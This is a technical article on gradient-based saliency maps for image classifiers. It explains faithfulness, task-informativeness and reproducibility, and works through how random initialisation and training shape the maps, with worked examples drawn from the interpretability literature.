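# How the training state of a neural network affects the reliability of its gradient-based saliency maps

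## Saliency maps, training, and three meanings of "reliable"

A saliency map, also called a sensitivity map or pixel attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap, with high scores shown as bright areas, and use it to find out which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on. Many common methods use gradients, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. These exist whether or not the network has learned anything, so a network with random weights yields a map in the same format and colours as a fully trained classifier. How useful the map is depends on how far training has progressed and what the reader wants to use it for.

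### The gradient map

An image classifier is a function. The input is a long list of pixel values, and the output is one raw score per class, the logit, which a last step (the softmax) turns into probabilities that add up to one. The weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine which function it is. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ with logit $S_c$, the gradient map is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel:

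$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

An entry of 0.5 means that a tiny increase in that pixel's value raises the logit by half as much.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a two-pixel "image" and the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The derivative is $w_1$ with respect to the first pixel and $w_2$ with respect to the second, so the map is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every image.

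Deep networks are not linear, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends the idea to them with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image, the logit is approximately $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at that image. The entries of $w$ have the same role as $w_1$ and $w_2$, except that they differ from image to image. All of them can be computed in a single pass of backpropagation, which is also used to compute derivatives for training.

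Two conventions go back to the same paper. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keep the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. They also use logits rather than probabilities. In describing a companion technique that searches for an image with a high class score, they explain that a probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a white ball on a dark background can have positive derivatives where a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. The sign therefore often depends on the setting in photographs, and taking the absolute value removes that dependence. It also discards useful information for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard data set.

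### Five methods built on gradients

The plain gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output. This problem is called saturation, and it motivates several of the alternatives to the plain gradient.

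Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the two-pixel example it gives $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, exactly what each pixel adds to the score. A pixel with value zero always gets zero saliency, however strongly the network responds to it. The estimate also fails near a flat stretch, as the gradient does.

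Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the method returns $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the full change in the score.

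SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues used noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little gain beyond 50 copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, but the average of their absolute values is not the gradient of any such function.

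Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it lets a derivative through only if the unit was active and the derivative is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, describes the result as an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient. Arguments that rely on exact derivatives therefore do not apply to this method.

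Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which shows where in the image some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the derivative of the logit over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. For the networks in the paper, this gives a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image. The map is smoother than a gradient map partly because it is coarser.

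### From random weights to approximate convergence

Training starts from random initialisation, in which the software draws every weight from a fixed probability distribution, such as a bell curve with its tails cut off. A network that still has these starting weights is untrained. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out how it would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) describe a typical small case in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, with 13,872 training examples, batches of 512 and ten epochs. An epoch is then about 27 steps, so even the first checkpoint is already some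 distance from the random start.

Approximate convergence is the stage at which further training barely changes the loss. The ordinary loss has no term for the derivatives with respect to the pixels, and Smilkov and colleagues see no reason to expect that usual training makes those derivatives vary smoothly. A flat loss curve can also hide errors in the quantity that the loss does measure. In another example from Howard and colleagues, a small network approximates the solution of a differential equation, and its loss settles at 0.00037. That corresponds to a typical error in the equation of about 0.019 at the 50 points used for training. A rigorous bound that also covers every point in between is 0.077, four times as large, with the worst errors at the two ends of the interval. This example doesn't involve a saliency map, but the same caution applies. A settled loss doesn't show that the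 map has settled, so the map needs a separate check.

The word "warm-up" has two unrelated uses. Learning-rate warm-up is a gradual increase in the step size at the start of training, which helps keep the first updates from being too large. Saliency warm-up is an initial period of ordinary training, before the method starts to compute or use saliency maps. One run can have both. For example, the step size might rise over the first five epochs while the saliency part of the method stays off until the twentieth. In the rest of the text, "warm-up" alone means saliency warm-up.

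### Faithful, task-informative, reproducible

People who call a saliency map reliable may have any of three properties in mind.

A map is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network responds to, whether or not the network performs well. Sarpong and Commey use the word similarly, for an attribution that describes what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input. A map is *task-informative* if it shows which pixels carry information about the correct label. It is *reproducible* if it stays much the same after retraining the network from a different random initialization.

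The gradient map of an untrained network is the exact derivative of the function the network computes. Random weights define a function just as trained weights do, and Sundararajan and colleagues stress that gradients depend only on that function, not on how the network implements it. The map can therefore be perfectly faithful to the network and still contain nothing about the task, because the function itself contains nothing about it. For example, Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient map of a linear model with random weights is an image of white noise, which is an accurate map of that model.

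The two-pixel function shows that a map can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the first pixel determines the label, the second is pure noise, and random initialisation gives the weights (0.1, −0.7). The gradient map is then also (0.1, −0.7), which correctly shows that the score responds seven times as strongly to the second pixel as to the first. But it points to the wrong pixel for anyone who wants to know where the label comes from. Another random start might give (−0.4, 0.2), a different map that is also faithful to its network and useless for the task. Training brings both networks to something like (3, 0), where the map has all three properties.

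Suppose instead that the two pixels always have the same value, so that either one reveals the label. Only the sum of the weights affects the output on such images. Plain gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step, so their difference keeps its random initial value. If the best sum is 2, a network that starts at (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.6, 0.4), and one that starts at (−0.3, 0.9) ends at (0.4, 1.6). The two networks give identical answers on every image of this kind. Both saliency maps are faithful and highlight pixels that carry the label, but they rank the pixels in opposite order, so the map is not reproducible even though both networks have fully converged.

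Reproducibility alone also proves little. An edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, gives the same output for a given image whatever the network, because it doesn't use one. Adebayo and colleagues show that this output can look very similar to some popular saliency maps.

A low training loss does not guarantee a task-informative map either. Adebayo and colleagues ran randomisation tests, which compare a network's maps with those of a deliberately spoiled copy. In one test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient maps are exact derivatives of functions that have memorised the training labels, so training alone does not make a map informative. The labels must be related to the images, and the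 network must have learned a relationship that holds beyond the training set.

Even a faithful gradient map is limited, because the derivative describes only the response to tiny changes. As the saturation example shows, it can reveal little about the response to larger ones. Smilkov and colleagues moved along a line between two images that a person could not tell apart, both of which the network classified correctly, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. They leave open whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects pixels the network really uses or meaningless local variation. In the terms used here, a gradient map is always faithful to the function's local slope, but treating that slope as an explanation of how the network reached its decision requires a further assumption.

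This is also why bad maps are hard to diagnose. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate a model's errors from those of the attribution method, and Christoph Molnar complains in his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* that explanations have no ground truth to compare them with. An untrained network is a rare case that is easy to diagnose, at least with the plain gradient, because the method has worked and the fault lies with the network.

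### Who meets the problem

One group is people who look at saliency maps while a network is still in training, as in the case with 27 steps per epoch. Qi's network in that tutorial takes a list of 1,229 numbers, one for each prime below 10,000, that describe an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation), and predicts whether an invariant of the curve called its rank is 0 or 1. Qi computed the gradient of the logits at every epoch, averaged over curves the network had not trained on. At epoch 1 the map was unstructured noise. By epoch 4 it was smooth along the list of primes, and by epoch 7 it was concentrated on the small ones. Somebody who had only the first checkpoint might have concluded that the information about rank is spread evenly over all the primes, or that the gradient method does not work on such data. Unlike most users of saliency maps, Qi could check the later maps against evidence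 from outside the network, because averages over many curves already showed that the two ranks differ most at small primes.

The other group builds saliency into training, where a poor map changes the weights as well as misleading the reader. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work based on the view that the quality of an explanation depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method. It lists gradient penalties and explanation constraints among the ways to intervene during training. These methods differ in what they need from an early map. A penalty that pushes the gradient towards zero on pixels an annotator has marked as irrelevant needs only a faithful map, which an untrained network supplies. A method that hides or keeps the highest-scoring pixels, on the assumption that they show the object, needs a task-informative map from the first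 step at which it acts, which a saliency warm-up is supposed to provide.

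## Theory: what the gradients of an untrained network contain

A saliency map made before the first training step can only reflect the network's random initial weights, its architecture, and which ReLUs the image switches on or off. How much each contributes depends on the network and the saliency method, and a few cases are simple enough to work out exactly.

### A random linear model

For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with weights drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, the gradient map is $w$ for every image, which is the white noise mentioned earlier. SmoothGrad does not remove this noise, because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while the randomness is in the weights. Every copy has the same gradient $w$, so the average is also $w$.

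Gradient times input gives $x_i w_i$ at each pixel. For Integrated Gradients, the derivation that Adebayo and colleagues print contains a slip. They put a factor $\alpha$ inside the integral and arrive at $(x - x') \odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. But the gradient of a linear function is $w$ at every point between the baseline and the image, so no such factor arises:

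$$IG(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

Only the corrected scores satisfy completeness. For weights (0.1, −0.7), the image (1, 2) and a black baseline, they are 0.1 and −1.4, which add up to the network's output of −1.3. The halved scores add up to −0.65. A constant factor doesn't change how the map looks, so Adebayo and colleagues are still right that Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the image on a random linear model.

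The image is visible in the map because black pixels score zero and the typical size of other pixels' scores grows with pixel value. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average size of a pixel's score, $|x_i w_i|$, is $|x_i|\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A white digit on a black background therefore appears as a speckled digit on a clean background.

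To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues kept an image $x$ fixed, replaced the gradients with two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially in images with many zeros. For example, suppose a fifth of the pixels have the value 1, the rest are zero, and $u$ and $v$ are independent normal noise. In a large image, the absolute values of the two products have a correlation of about 0.58, while the signed products have a correlation of zero.

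With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients also equals gradient times input in ReLU networks of any depth that have no biases (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums). Multiplying the image by a positive number leaves the gradient of such a network unchanged, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. The line from the baseline to the image contains only dimmer copies of the image, so the gradient is constant along it. The same holds for an untrained ReLU network whose biases start at zero.

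### One random convolution

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies one random 3-by-3 filter, then a ReLU at each position, and then adds up the results (sum-pooling). Even the plain gradient of this network marks edges in the image.

A one-dimensional version shows why. Let the output at position $i$ before the ReLU be

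$$o_i = x_{i-1} - 2x_i + 1.5x_{i+1}$$

and let $a_i$ be 1 if $o_i$ is positive and 0 if it is not. Pixel $j$ contributes to three outputs: to number $j+1$ with weight 1, to number $j$ with weight −2, and to number $j-1$ with weight 1.5. Only the outputs that are switched on pass a derivative back, so the gradient of the summed score is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_j} = a_{j+1} - 2a_j + 1.5a_{j-1}$$

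Now take a signal that jumps from 1 to 3 between the third and fourth pixels and stays constant on either side.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output $o$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Switch $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Only the fourth output is off. In flat regions, dark or bright, all three switches are on, so the gradient is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. Near the jump, the sum is missing one term, which gives gradients of −0.5, 2.5 and −1 at pixels 3, 4 and 5. A map of absolute values therefore shows a bright mark at the edge.

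The mark doesn't measure contrast, because a jump from 1 to 30 switches off the same output as a jump from 1 to 3 and gives the same map. A jump from 1 to 1.5 switches nothing off and leaves the map flat. The map also depends on the filter. With all the filter's signs reversed, only the fourth output is on, and the gradient is −1, 2 and −1.5 at the edge and exactly zero elsewhere, which makes a cleaner outline. A filter whose weights all have the same sign marks nothing in an image of positive values, because its outputs are either all on or all off. Nine independent weights, each as likely to be positive as negative, all have the same sign with a probability of 1 in 256.

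So the outline comes from the convolution and the image. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutions.

### Why another random network gives noise

Sum-pooling gives every position the same weight, but some classifiers end in a fully connected layer, which gives each position its own. Suppose the outputs at positions 1 to 7 in the example have the random weights 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.4. The gradients at pixels 2 to 6 are then 3.65, −3.4, 2.3, −3.1 and 3.85. Pixel 4, which stood out before, now has the smallest score in absolute value, so the saliency map no longer shows the edge.

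Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that with many random filters and a random fully connected last layer, the gradient map approximates Gaussian noise. Edges don't stand out in the map because a random filter and its negative are equally likely, and exactly one of the two responds to a given image patch. About half the filters are therefore active at any patch, whether it contains an edge or is flat.

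Here, the map shows noise or an outline depending on whether the last layer distinguishes positions. Many classifiers average each filter's output over the whole image before applying random class weights. In such a network with one convolutional layer, the formula above applies to each filter separately, so the map is again constant in flat areas and different at edges, however many filters there are.

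Nie and colleagues prove in their first theorem that Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, approximately returns the input image on the network they analyse, whichever class the user selects. The method discards negative derivatives, so the random class weights have a positive average instead of cancelling out. The filters that respond to an image patch each have a positive product with it, so their average points in the direction of the patch. The overlapping patches approximately rebuild the image when added together. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand 3-by-3 colour filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

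One test of this theory used a photograph of a tabby cat. In an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat and the plain gradient produced noise. In an untrained fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, both methods produced noise. An average over 256 filters is fairly stable because each filter has only 147 weights, whereas each hidden unit in the fully connected network has 150,528. On smaller images, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did not match the quality of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

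Architecture can also impose patterns that don't depend on the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied with a stride of 2 to a uniform 16-by-16 image. Because the filter moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradients therefore form a regular grid in which one pixel in four has a gradient of −1 and the rest have 1.

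Another such pattern is a bright spot in the centre. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies the gradient of a single unit at the centre of the top layer. Averaged over random weights, this gradient is zero at every pixel, but its variance is largest in the middle and falls off in a bell shape, because central pixels have more paths to the unit. For 20 layers of 3-by-3 filters, the paper's formula gives the bell a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, while the region that can affect the unit is 41 pixels wide. A map of that unit is therefore noise with a bright centre, where photographers also tend to put their subject. The map of a logit that draws equally on units across the whole image would not have this spot.

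### Deep networks and shattered gradients

Dirksen and colleagues (latest version October 2026) precisely describe the gradient of a deep, fully connected ReLU network at one fixed image. The gradient is a product of the layers' weight matrices, with the units that are off removed. When the weights are Gaussian and any biases are symmetric around zero, replacing the on/off pattern with independent coin flips barely changes the gradient's distribution. If everything above the first layer is held fixed, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over the active first-layer units, in which each unit's weight for that pixel is multiplied by a number determined by the layers above. This sum is Gaussian because the weights are. If $Z$ is the list of these numbers and $N$ is the number of units per layer, the gradients at different pixels are independent noise, each with variance $2\lVert Z \rVert^2/N$.

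This formula contains neither the image nor the pixel's position, so a photograph of a dog and a frame of static give maps from practically the same distribution. Depth enters only through $Z$, which sets the overall scale, and Dirksen and colleagues show that this scale stays within constant bounds if the layers are wide enough relative to the depth. Their main theorem shows that in sufficiently wide networks with $L$ hidden layers and no biases, the longest gradient for any image is only about $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ times as long as the typical one, so no image could produce a much stronger map. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) extends guarantees about the size of gradients to networks with sparse or weakly correlated random weights, but those guarantees do not describe the pattern of the map.

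In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how a network's gradient changes with its input, which determines how a saliency map changes with the image. They started with a network that takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the weights of the active units. As the input rises, units switch on one after another and each adds its weight, so the derivative follows a random walk and is similar at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, and its value at one input did not help predict its value at the next. They call this loss of similarity shattering.

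Their explanation counts paths. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit per layer, and the gradient is the sum, over all paths whose units are all active, of the product of the weights along the path. With $N$ units in each of $L$ layers and half of them active, there are $(N/2)^L$ active paths. The standard initialisation gives each path a variance of $(2/N)^L$, so the gradient's variance is 1. Different paths are uncorrelated, and two inputs therefore have correlated gradients only through the paths that are active for both. If a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both inputs, there are $(N/4)^L$ shared paths, and the correlation is

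$$\left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

Residual connections, also called skip connections, add a layer's input to its output. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, which falls more slowly but still exponentially. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one within a batch. In a residual network, it slows the decline further, to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ at large depth, where $\beta$ is a factor by which the designer scales each layer's contribution. The following values come from the formulas of Balduzzi and colleagues.

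| Layers | No residual connections | Residual, no batch normalisation | Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 50 | effectively 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

These figures apply to pairs of inputs whose activations overlap no more than expected by chance. Nearly identical images overlap more. If two images share 95 per cent of their active units in every layer, the same count of paths gives a correlation of $0.95^L$ in a network without residual connections, or 0.29 at 24 layers and 0.08 at 50. The correlation still falls with depth, but more slowly than for inputs that overlap only by chance.

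The assumption about overlap also depends on batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the shared quarter holds on average with batch normalisation, but that without it the overlap rises with depth until most units in a deep layer are either on for every input or off for every input. This agrees with the finding in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) that deep random ReLU networks make different inputs increasingly alike. Batch normalisation has the opposite effect. In an example from *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), two nearly identical batches of 64 inputs become less alike with depth, even in a network without ReLUs. The rate of $1/2^L$ is therefore a poor guide to deep plain networks without batch normalisation.

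The proofs cover fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, Balduzzi and colleagues rely on experiments with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the gradients of 256 images in untrained networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation. Without residual connections, the similarities between the gradients of related images disappeared quickly as depth increased. With residual connections and $\beta = 0.1$, they were still visible at 50 layers.

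Shattering means that two photographs that look identical may have unrelated saliency maps. In the linear model, SmoothGrad's noisy copies of an image all gave the same map, but in a fully shattered network each copy gives independent noise. An average of 50 signed maps therefore shrinks to about a seventh of the original size, and an average of absolute values approaches an even grey. Both averages look smoother than a single map but contain no more information about the task. These results apply only at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but their analysis doesn't cover it.

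### Why "the map for dog" has no meaning yet

A gradient map is computed for one class, such as "dog". In an untrained network, the map for "dog" is only the map for, say, output 5, because the name is linked to that output only by an entry in a list. The software draws the weights of output 5 from the same distribution as those of output 6, and the network doesn't use the list to compute its scores. Swapping the names "dog" and "truck" would therefore change nothing in the network. The names first make a difference during training, when the loss compares the outputs with the correct labels.

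The network's guesses can hide this. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that the architecture can lead an untrained network to assign every image to the same class, even without explicit biases. The activation function, max-pooling, depth and image preprocessing affect how strong this tendency is. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes the condition for it by comparing how much the average scores differ between outputs with how much each score varies between images. If two outputs have average scores of 0.6 and −0.4, and each varies by only about 0.1 from image to image, the first scores higher on practically every image. No class has an advantage over many random starts, but a single network may consistently predict "dog", and its maps of the highest-scoring class will then consistently be labelled "dog".

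Differences between the maps for different classes are no better evidence that the maps are meaningful. Nie and colleagues chose two random logits for each of 10,000 photographs and measured the distance between the two logits' maps. Plain gradient maps differed much more than Guided Backpropagation maps in both trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image network. It is reasonable to require a saliency method to be sensitive to the chosen class, but the plain gradient meets this requirement even when the class weights are random, because each output has its own noise.

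With the same random weights, an untrained VGG-16 gave a noisy gradient map of the tabby cat and a finely detailed Guided Backpropagation map. In a network with sum-pooling, such as the one-filter network, the plain gradient can also show an outline. So neither noise nor a sensible outline is evidence that a network has learned anything.

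## Theory: how training changes the gradient map, and what it leaves in place

Training overwrites the random starting values in a gradient map only where the training images and their labels push the weights in some direction. The other values stay the same. A model with three pixels shows both effects.

### Three pixels

Suppose each image has three pixels and a label of +1 or −1. Pixel 1 always equals the label. Pixel 2 is always 0, like the corner of a scanned digit. Pixel 3 is +1 or −1 at random. The training set contains the four possible images equally often. The model computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x$, whose gradient map is $w$, and predicts +1 if the score is positive.

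Logistic regression trains this model with the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, where $y$ is the label. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the images at every step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \cdot \text{average of } \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{y f(x)}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, 1 in this example. The product $y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct. Images with low margins influence the update most.

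Suppose the random initial weights are $w = (0.1, 0.8, -0.5)$. The margin is −0.4 for images whose third pixel matches the label and 0.6 for the others, so the factors $1/(1 + e^{y f(x)})$ are 0.60 and 0.35. The weight on pixel 1 gains their average, 0.48, and the weight on pixel 3 gains half their difference, 0.12. The weight on pixel 2 doesn't change, because that pixel is zero in every image.

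| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Loss | Pixel 2 ÷ pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.675 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | −0.38 | 0.462 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.29 | 0.338 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.097 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.80 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.80 | about 0 | 0.000001 | 0.06 |

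After one step both margins are positive, so the model classifies every image correctly, but the map still ranks the empty pixel first. The informative pixel ranks first only at step two, so perfect accuracy does not guarantee a correct ranking.

Pixel 3 fades because its weight is half the gap between the margins of the two kinds of image. The margins grow separately, and the smaller one grows faster, so the weight shrinks towards zero. The weight of pixel 2 stays at 0.8 throughout training. The map represents the model faithfully here, since an image with the value 1 in that pixel would score 0.8 higher, but the training data contain no such image.

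Weight decay, a common addition to training, multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight of pixel 2 falls to 0.29 after 100 steps and to 0.005 after 500. The weight of pixel 1 stops growing at about 3.36, where the update from the data loss balances the decay.

### Directions outside the training data

In any linear model, the gradient of the loss on one image is a multiple of that image. After any number of steps, the weights are therefore

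$$w(t) = w(0) + \sum_n c_n(t)\, x_n$$

where the $x_n$ are the training images and the $c_n(t)$ are numbers that depend on the training run. The sum always lies in the span of the training images, the set of all their weighted sums. The part of $w(0)$ perpendicular to the span never changes. This is also true with small batches and with momentum, which only adds up earlier gradients. It need not be true of Adam, a popular training method that rescales the update for each weight separately. If one pixel is always half as bright as another, gradient descent changes their weights in the ratio 1 to 2, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount.

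The unchanged part can be large. A thousand colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 values each but span at most 1,000 dimensions, so the weights keep their starting values in at least 2,072 dimensions. If the starting weights are independent and equally variable, about two thirds of the squared length of the original noise map remains after training.

Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the leftover weight of a pixel that is always zero. It doesn't help with the pair of identical pixels from the first section, where training never changes the difference between the two weights. The leftover weight is +0.6 on one pixel and −0.6 on the other. When both pixels equal 1, these amounts cancel in the score but remain in the map.

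Training is slow to change the weights in directions along which the images vary only slightly. In linear regression with a squared loss, each gradient descent step multiplies the weight error along a principal axis of the data by $1 - \eta v$, where $v$ is the variance along that axis and $\eta$ is the learning rate. An axis with a ten-thousandth of another's variance takes roughly ten thousand times as many steps to learn, and its random initial weights stay in the gradient map until then.

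Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a related theorem for ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. The network is $N(x) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$, with $m$ hidden units, no biases, and each $u_i$ fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Training uses the logistic loss and changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$. The training images have $d$ pixels and lie exactly in a linear subspace, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to all of them.

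The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is again a sum of multiples of training images, so the perpendicular part of each $w_i$ keeps its random value. Whether a unit is active on an image in the subspace depends only on the other part of $w_i$. The frozen parts of the active units are therefore still independent noise after training, and they add up in the gradient map. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$ and $k$ units are active on the image, the length of this leftover gradient satisfies

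$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2m}} \;\le\; \text{length} \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

Each bound holds with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. The standard initialisation has $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$.

Melamed and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the variance lies in 153 of 784 dimensions for the MNIST handwritten digits and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If the digits lay exactly in those 153 dimensions and half the units were active, the leftover gradient would have a length between 0.45 and 0.90. The untrained network's whole gradient map has a length of about 0.7, so most of the original noise would remain, though real digits lie only approximately in those dimensions.

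The upper bound suggests two ways to reduce the leftover. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks it in proportion, and weight decay multiplies the bound by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps. Weight decay can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the leftover halves about every 13,900 steps, or 35 epochs for 50,000 images in batches of 128. Networks whose loss flattens sooner still contain much of the leftover.

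Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere and on digits projected to 32 dimensions. They measured how far they had to move an input to change the predicted class. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant increased this distance for movements perpendicular to the data's subspace and barely changed it for movements within that subspace. This is what the theory predicts if the smaller starting weights remove noise without affecting what the network learns.

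The freezing occurs in any network with a fully connected first layer, even if the outer weights are trained, because first-layer updates are still multiples of the training images. But training the later layers can amplify or shrink the frozen noise's effect on the output, so the bounds no longer apply. In a convolutional network, the corresponding updates are sums of image patches. A 3-by-3 colour filter has 27 weights, and patches of photographs normally vary in all 27 directions, so this mechanism leaves no filter weights frozen. Even at a pixel that is always black, the gradient depends on filters trained on other parts of the image.

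Convolutional networks can still be sensitive to changes outside the data. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps with the directions in which realistic images can vary, as estimated by a generative model. Good accuracy on new images was not enough to align the gradients with those directions. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input tended to align better than the plain gradient. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, improved the alignment on every data set.

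### What it means for a map to converge

In the three-pixel model, the weight of pixel 1 never settles. A data set is separable if some weights classify every training image correctly, and the logistic loss then has no finite minimum, because larger weights always lower it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) describe what happens instead in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. For a linear model and a small enough step size,

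$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The raw gradient map therefore grows without limit, but its direction approaches that of $\hat{w}$, because late in training almost all of the push comes from the images with the smallest margins. A map divided by its own length, or by its largest entry, can converge although the raw map does not.

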